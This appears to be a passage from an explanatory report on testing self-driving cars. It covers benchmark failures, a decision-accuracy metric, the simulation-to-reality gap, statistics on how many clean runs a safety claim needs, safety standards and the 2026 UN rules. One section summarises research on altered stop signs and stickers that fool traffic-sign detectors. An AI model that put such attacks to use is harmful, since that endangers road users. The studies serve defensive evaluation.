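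TransFuser++ made a similar mistake with its own sensors. At one blocked road, it correctly detected a vehicle, planned to continue at full speed and hit it. In other tests it failed earlier, at detection, and drew no box around a large obstacle that was clearly visible in its lidar data. Some of its recognition errors did no harm. When a car was parked at an odd angle, TransFuser++ often reported the usual angle but sometimes steered around the car anyway.

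SimLingo both drives and describes the scene in words, which gives some indication of what went wrong. When pedestrians were walking along its lane, it collided in 87% of cases, and its text often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The text is an imperfect guide, though. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared SimLingo's driving with and without text on another set of simulated routes. Generating text improved the driving on 14.5% of routes and worsened it on 23.6%.

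Subtracting PlanT's loss from another model's doesn't show how much recognition contributed, because the models also differ in design and training. A fairer comparison would keep the driving model the same and change only the quality of its information about the scene.

### How much better recognition helps

*AutoAgent0* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind. It describes software that checks each path a driving model proposes against a separate list of detected objects. If no proposed path looks safe, the software searches for another manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around the obstacle. The researchers added these parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, an existing driving model, without retraining it. These are the results on Fail2Drive, averaged over familiar and changed routes:

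| System | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Plus path checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Plus better information about the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Plus recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The full system with true information about the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Checking paths prevented almost four fifths of collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because the car could reject a dangerous path without having a better one. More accurate information then raised the success rate by 14 percentage points. Replacing the full system's detections with the simulator's true data added another 7 points. Recognition errors therefore account for a substantial share of the failures, but even with the true data the car failed on about one route in ten.

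The researchers had used some of the routes to calibrate the system. On the 80 pairs they had not used, the full system still raised success from 63.8% to 83.8%, so calibration doesn't explain the gain. The system takes seconds to choose a recovery manoeuvre because it relies on a large vision-language model. That delay may be acceptable for a car stuck behind an obstacle, but not for one about to hit a pedestrian.

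Newer driving models on their own still do worse on changed routes than on familiar ones. BridgeDrive, the strongest that *AutoAgent0* tested, succeeded on 95.0% of familiar routes and 75.0% of changed ones.

Better decisions can also improve driving without better detectors. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, added separate driving skills, such as merging and passing obstacles, to a driving model called AutoMoT. On Longest6, a set of 36 routes that they used only for testing, AutoMoT's driving score was 25 on its own, 36 with the first version of the added software and 52 with the third. The recognition networks were the same in all three versions, although the researchers improved how the software combined their outputs. They revised the third version using Fail2Drive, so Longest6 is a fairer test than Fail2Drive of how it handles new routes.

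### Gaps too narrow to drive through

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) test a different part of driving: whether the car stops when it should. In one CARLA test, they placed two parked cars on opposite sides of the road and narrowed the gap between them from 3.64 metres to nothing in 12 steps. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, but they counted any gap under 2.30 metres as blocked to allow for mirrors and a safety margin.

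Each model was tested on gaps of different widths to measure how often it tried to drive through and how often it got through without touching anything. The width at which either rate crosses 50% is a "failure boundary". For TFv6, a newer relative of TransFuser++, the two boundaries were 2.82 and 2.84 metres, so it rarely attempted a gap it couldn't manage. SimLingo attempted every gap, including the closed one, but usually got through without contact only when the gap was at least about 3.38 metres wide.

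The next table covers the four blocked widths, with three runs at each:

| Model | Stopped, out of 12 runs | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 44.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 |

SimLingo got the highest score by hitting the parked cars every time. Progress along the route can outweigh the penalty for a collision, so a car that forces its way through can score higher than one that correctly stops. This is a reason to look at success rates and individual failures as well as driving scores, in Fail2Drive and elsewhere.

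Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy, which is the average of two shares:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable gaps passed cleanly + share of blocked gaps where the car stopped)

A car that always stops scores 0.5. Averaged over this test and two tests with oncoming traffic, TFv6 scored 0.60, the best of the learned models, and BridgeDrive scored 0.26.

The traffic tests required a left turn across a line of oncoming cars. In 29 cases per model, the gaps were too short and the car should have waited. TFv6 waited in six cases, BridgeDrive in three and the other learned models in none. Even the hand-written program, which has access to true data, waited in only 13. The definition of "too short" includes a half-second safety margin, but changing the margin did not affect which models came first and last.

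These tests don't separate recognition errors from decision errors. SimLingo may have failed to detect the parked cars, or detected them and kept going. TransFuser++ stopped for parked cars every time but drove into Fail2Drive's walls, perhaps because its training data included parked cars.

With only three runs per width, small differences between models mean little. CARLA itself adds some randomness. Five runs of one test with the same settings produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

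### Altered traffic signs

Researchers have followed one laboratory failure from image classifiers to commercial cars. In an influential early demonstration, Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs so that an image classifier mislabeled them. A detector in a moving car, however, has to find the sign at changing distances and angles.

Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that this difference would protect cars. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they photographed printed, altered signs from several distances and found that most no longer misled the detector, especially from farther away. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they reported that the signs from the early demonstration did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. They saw no evidence that any pattern could mislead a detector across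 a wide range of distances, angles and lighting.

That conclusion was soon out of date. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) confirms that the original alterations were not enough to fool detectors but describes others designed to do so, including stickers that made a detector report stop signs that weren't there.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes the more practical objection that a car should not depend on detecting every sign. Wind blows stop signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. A car has to handle all of these safely. This is a sensible design requirement, but it isn't evidence that existing cars meet it.

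Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how altered stop signs affected a complete simulated driving system. They filmed ordinary and altered signs from 4 to 45 metres away and recorded how often four detectors found them. They then applied those detection rates to a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. The most effective alteration succeeded 71.2% of the time by the usual measure, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

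The 71.2% is itself misleading. It comes from YOLOv2, an older detector that found these signs at the following rates:

| Distance | Ordinary sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20 to 25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25 to 45 m | 0% | 0% |

The researchers averaged the misses over nine distance bands, four of which make up the last row. The same calculation for the ordinary sign gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the alteration added only about 5 percentage points. Most of its apparent success came from distances at which YOLOv2 couldn't detect any stop sign.

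The other detectors worked at longer range, but the alterations had little effect on them at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. YOLOv3 still found one of the altered signs in 90.4% of pictures taken from 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracking software had picked up the sign before the car had to brake.

The result has two limits. The simulation treated misses as independent, but a real alteration might hide a sign in many successive pictures. It also applies only to the alterations that existed at the time. When Wang and colleagues designed new ones with the whole driving system in mind, the share of simulations in which the car ran the stop sign rose by about 70 percentage points.

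Tests of commercial cars also give mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently misled one car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four models from best-selling brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration, two worked every time and 28 had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.7%. The average in the original laboratory studies was 51.6%. A researcher who tested only one car could easily have concluded that altered signs always work or that they never do.

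One likely reason for the low rate is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 90% of pictures and processes 20 pictures of it. If errors are independent between pictures, the chance of missing the sign every time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But memory also makes false positives last longer. If the detector has a 10% chance of reporting a nonexistent sign in each picture, it has about an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 pictures, and the car will then keep the false sign in memory.

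The tests of the four models measured whether the car showed the sign to the driver, not whether the car stopped or slowed down. An attentive driver can still see a sign that the car misses.

Fail2Drive also includes stop signs partly covered by snow, stickers or other material. Three of the four models examined in detail drove as before, but SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. SimLingo had generally recognized the signs, but it stopped too far before the line, which CARLA counted as a violation.

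## What counts as enough evidence that a car can cope?

Nobody has established how often failures found in simulation recur on real roads. In one experiment, tests that had failed in simulation were repeated on a track with a full-size car, and five of the eight runs were unsafe. A clean record is harder to interpret than a failure, because it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that a car fails less than once in 1,000 runs. For reasons like these, the main safety standards and the first global rules on self-driving cars, which a United Nations forum approved in June 2026, rely on several kinds of evidence instead of one test score.

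### From simulation to the test track

Researchers call the difference between simulated and real driving the reality gap. It can cause false confidence, when a car passes in simulation but fails in reality, or false alarms, when it fails only in simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They give no overall rate at which simulated failures recur in real driving, and one would be hard to derive from these studies because only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. More of them compared sensor data or detections (107) or driving behaviour (96).

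Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran one scenario both in a simulator and at a test site in California. A Lincoln sedan running Apollo, the open-source driving software from Baidu, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions with different timings, of which 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven versions and repeated them on the track with a dummy:

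| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was useful for choosing track tests. If the unsafe and safe versions had been equally dangerous on the track, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But five out of eight is a poor estimate of how often simulated failures generally recur on the track. The true rate for these tests could be from about 25% to 90%, and the eight runs covered only two versions of one scenario.

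One of the 15 runs predicted to be safe in simulation was unsafe on the track. The car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings to find out why the six runs were unsafe. They attributed four to planning, one to prediction and one to detection. The only collision happened because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Apollo found obstacles with lidar, so this was not a failure of image recognition.

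### Sensor realism, vehicle physics and repeatability

A simulator can be wrong about what the sensors pick up or about how the car moves. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated these errors with a small model car on indoor tracks. One driving program steered using camera pictures, and another used lidar to find obstacles. The researchers compared ordinary real driving with a full simulation, and with two mixtures in which the real car moved but some or all of its sensor data came from the simulator. The table shows how many runs ended with the car leaving the track or hitting an obstacle:

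| Program and course | Real driving | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

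The camera program produced only false alarms on the hard course and only false confidence in the unfamiliar room. It had been trained on real pictures, so the simulator's pictures were themselves a distribution shift, which may explain the false alarms. When the researchers also bypassed the lidar program's detection and gave it the obstacles' true positions, it had no failures in eight real runs or eight simulated ones. This suggests that faulty detection had caused the four real failures and that the simulator had not revealed them.

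Adding virtual objects to real sensor data reproduced the number of failures every time. This is promising for testing recognition, because the lighting, noise and background stay real. But the evidence comes from a few runs of a model car at walking pace, so it is weak evidence about a full-size car in traffic.

The simulator's physics was also poor. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one, and its left turns had a 45% smaller radius. These errors had little effect on the lidar program's path. When the program was given the true obstacle positions, its simulated and real paths differed by 0.25 metres, compared with 1.37 metres when it had to detect the obstacles itself. Steering software can correct small errors as the car moves, but it can't correct them in an emergency stop. The simulator made braking distances about 12% too short. For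 a car that needs 14 metres to stop, that is an error of 1.7 metres, so the simulator could show a near miss where the real car would collide.

Repeating a test doesn't always give the same result, even in simulation. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures of an Apollo car in a simulator were not fully reproducible. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of tests gave unstable results. Unstable results may be much more common in CARLA, the simulator used for many of the results on whole-car driving. Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially unstable, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a paper on unreliable software tests.

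Real tests vary even more. In five track runs of one version of the hesitating-pedestrian test, the car's closest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. A single pass or failure is therefore weak evidence, so testers should report how many repeats failed.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, which is to run each test in more than one simulator and put more trust in the failures they share. This can filter out failures caused by the quirks of one program. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with reality. If two simulators draw children on dark streets badly, they can produce the same wrong result.

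### How many clean runs a claim needs

If a car fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* independent clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean runs the limit is 1 in 1,000. Each failure along the way raises the number of runs required:

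| Failures observed | 95% upper limit | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | About 6,300 |

Most published tests are far too small to show that a car is reliable. IIHS made about four runs for each combination of clothing and light, and a car that stops four times in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 53%. Ten clean runs with the child dummy at night, the pass mark suggested earlier, would rule out only failure rates above 26%. Small tests can still expose a serious weakness, such as when a car hits the dummy four times out of four.

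A claim about a particular group of people must be based on tests that involve that group. If a car passes 3,000 tests with pedestrians and 3% of the pedestrians are children, roughly the share in the largest comparison by age, only 90 tests involve a child. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1 in 30 for children, compared with 1 in 1,000 for pedestrians overall.

The runs must also be independent. Repeating one scenario 3,000 times provides evidence about that scenario but little about others. The result applies only to the software version tested, so it may not hold after a developer retrains the detector.

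Track tests are too slow to reach these numbers. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 3,000 runs of one scenario would take about 60 working days. Counting deaths on real roads is even slower. If human drivers have about one fatal crash every 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse. Waymo's cars had driven a little over 200 million miles by 2026, and their software changed repeatedly during that time.

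Simulation makes it practical to run many tests, but more runs can't correct a biased simulator. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, divide the gap between simulated and real failure rates into three parts: chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. Larger samples reduce the chance variation but not the bias.

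One proposal is to check a simulator against a limited number of real runs. In an example with invented figures, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real encounters (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but get 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises their confidence to only 91%. After the developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes.

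The example uses near misses because collisions are too rare. If 500 real runs contain no collisions, a simulator that never produces one will match them, even though the real collision rate could be as high as 1 in 170. So passing this check doesn't prove that a simulator predicts rare crashes, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why stress tests don't give a crash rate

Testers choose stress tests because they expect trouble, so the share of failures says little about ordinary driving. To get a rate for ordinary driving, they have to weight each kind of situation by how often it occurs:

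overall failure rate = sum of (share of encounters × failure rate in that situation)

The following figures are invented:

| Situation | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing by day | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 |
| Adult crossing at night | 4.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.49 |
| Child stepping out between parked cars at night | 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 5.00 |

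This car fails in about 6.4 of every 100,000 encounters, or 1 in 15,500. If a tester ran each situation equally often and averaged the results, the failure rate would appear to be 1 in 60, about 260 times too high. The overall rate depends as much on how common each situation is as on how the car performs in it. If the child scenario made up 1% of encounters instead of 0.1%, the same car with the same software would fail eight times as often overall. Developers seldom know these shares accurately, and they change with the season, the neighbourhood and roadworks.

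Stress tests are usually better for finding rare faults, which random tests seldom trigger. But this depends on testers choosing the right situations. If a fault lies in a situation that makes up a fifth of ordinary driving, 1,000 random runs will include that situation about 200 times. A tester who divides 1,000 runs equally among 100 situations will test it only ten times.

The number of faults developers fix is also a poor measure of how much safer a car has become. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing dozens of these might help less than removing one that causes a failure every few years.

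### What the safety standards require

Three standards deal with the kinds of failure described so far. None is itself a law, but a regulator or customer can require developers to follow them.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards in a car with nothing broken. These hazards come from a "functional insufficiency", the term that NHTSA's head used in the letter about emergency scenes. The insufficiency leads to a hazard when there is a triggering condition, a circumstance in the scene that makes the system behave unsafely. If the Honda and the Mazda in the IIHS tests drove on because their software didn't recognise a person in reflective strips, the strips were the triggering condition.

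The standard distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. A developer reduces the risk from known scenarios by improving the system or narrowing its operational design domain. It looks for unknown scenarios through road driving, random simulation and searches such as falsification. A documented recognition failure moves a scenario from unknown to known, and the developer must then check whether its own car shares the weakness, estimate the risk, and test any remedy. Nobody can count the unknown scenarios that remain, so the developer must also argue that the risk from them is acceptably low.

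ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers safety requirements for the learned parts of a car, the data for training and testing them, and monitoring in use. For the higher miss rate for children, the relevant questions would be whether the training pictures included enough children at night, whether the detector has to meet a separate limit for children or only an average for all pedestrians, and whether it still meets that limit after retraining.

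UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is based on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists subjects that the argument must address but sets no pass mark for driving. A developer might claim that its car detects every pedestrian in time to stop at the speeds it drives. The finding about children challenges that claim. The developer could answer it with lidar results, a lower speed near schools, or a better detector, but a low average miss rate would not be an adequate answer.

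### Which rules are binding in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. They don't cover driver-assistance systems. The forum placed the same requirements under two international agreements with different legal effects, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the new regulation, No. 185, accept cars that another member has approved. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, has no such mutual recognition. A country that votes for the rules under that agreement agrees to consider adding them to its own law, but the vote does not make them law there.

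The secretary of the UN working group told AFP that the rules should enter into force in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a much earlier date, about a month after the vote. January is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, because its members have six months to object to a new regulation. If so, Regulation 185 does not yet bind any carmaker.

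The rules require a car to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary from a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the version under the 1998 agreement requires carmakers to:

- run a safety management system
- test virtually, on a track and on real roads
- write a safety case
- monitor and report on the cars after they go into service

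Simulation must be validated. WAM reports that virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", and an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, proposed two weeks before the vote, would make carmakers document the purpose and limits of each simulator. How closely a simulator must match reality is less clear. Guidance on the rules was still a draft in mid-2026, with a revision due that September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a UN workshop on replacing some physical tests with virtual ones left open questions about uncertainty and safety margins.

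The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They require carmakers seeking approval under them to provide evidence that any simulator they use is credible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard much like the UN's, that of a careful and competent human driver, but leaves most of the detail about evidence to later regulations. In 2025 the British government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

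In the United States, by contrast, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. This approach doesn't generally require developers to have their simulators validated before a car goes on the road. Some states, including California, also require permits.

The UN's announcement and the summaries of its rules mention no requirement to report results by age, skin tone or disability. An assessor might still ask for them as part of a safety case, since it would be hard to consider a car free from unreasonable risk if it regularly failed to detect wheelchair users. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk AI to examine their data for bias, but this duty does not apply directly to cars. Instead, the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

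### Fixed tests against safety cases

Fixed public tests, such as those run by Euro NCAP (the European safety-rating programme) and IIHS, put every car through the same scenarios. This lets buyers compare cars and prevents carmakers from choosing only the tests their cars pass. Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests use both adult and child dummies, which makes them one of the few sources of separate results by age.

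The weakness of fixed tests is that a carmaker can train for them, for example by tuning a system to the standard dummy's clothes. Parashar and Fan add that these tests need regular revision as cars change.

Some official tests also leave out recognition. Euro NCAP's procedure for virtual testing checks the simulation against physical tests but allows idealised perception, according to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues. A good result in such a test can show that a car responds well to a pedestrian it has detected, but not that it would detect her.

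A safety case can deal with the particular car, its sensors and the streets where it drives. For example, the developer of a robotaxi that has three kinds of sensor and never exceeds 50 km/h can explain why a camera's weakness in the dark is harmless in that car. A general test would not show this. But the developer writes the argument, chooses most of the evidence and knows far more about the system than the assessor. Companies can also define success differently, which makes their safety cases hard to compare.

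Incidents continued after Waymo's school bus recall, which illustrates why an argument that a car is safe needs checking against later events. Monitoring can reveal that such an argument was wrong, but only once cars are on the road, and it works poorly for rare events.

The UN rules combine the two approaches by requiring a safety case, physical tests and monitoring. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

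Assessors could make fixed tests harder to train for by publishing the logical scenario but keeping the exact values secret until the developer has submitted its software. For the child at night, the developer would know the range of heights, clothes, distances and speeds, but not which combinations the assessor would run. It could still tune its car to the published range, but a car that copes with the whole range can do most of what the test is meant to check. The assessor would have to choose a range that includes the people whom detectors miss most often.
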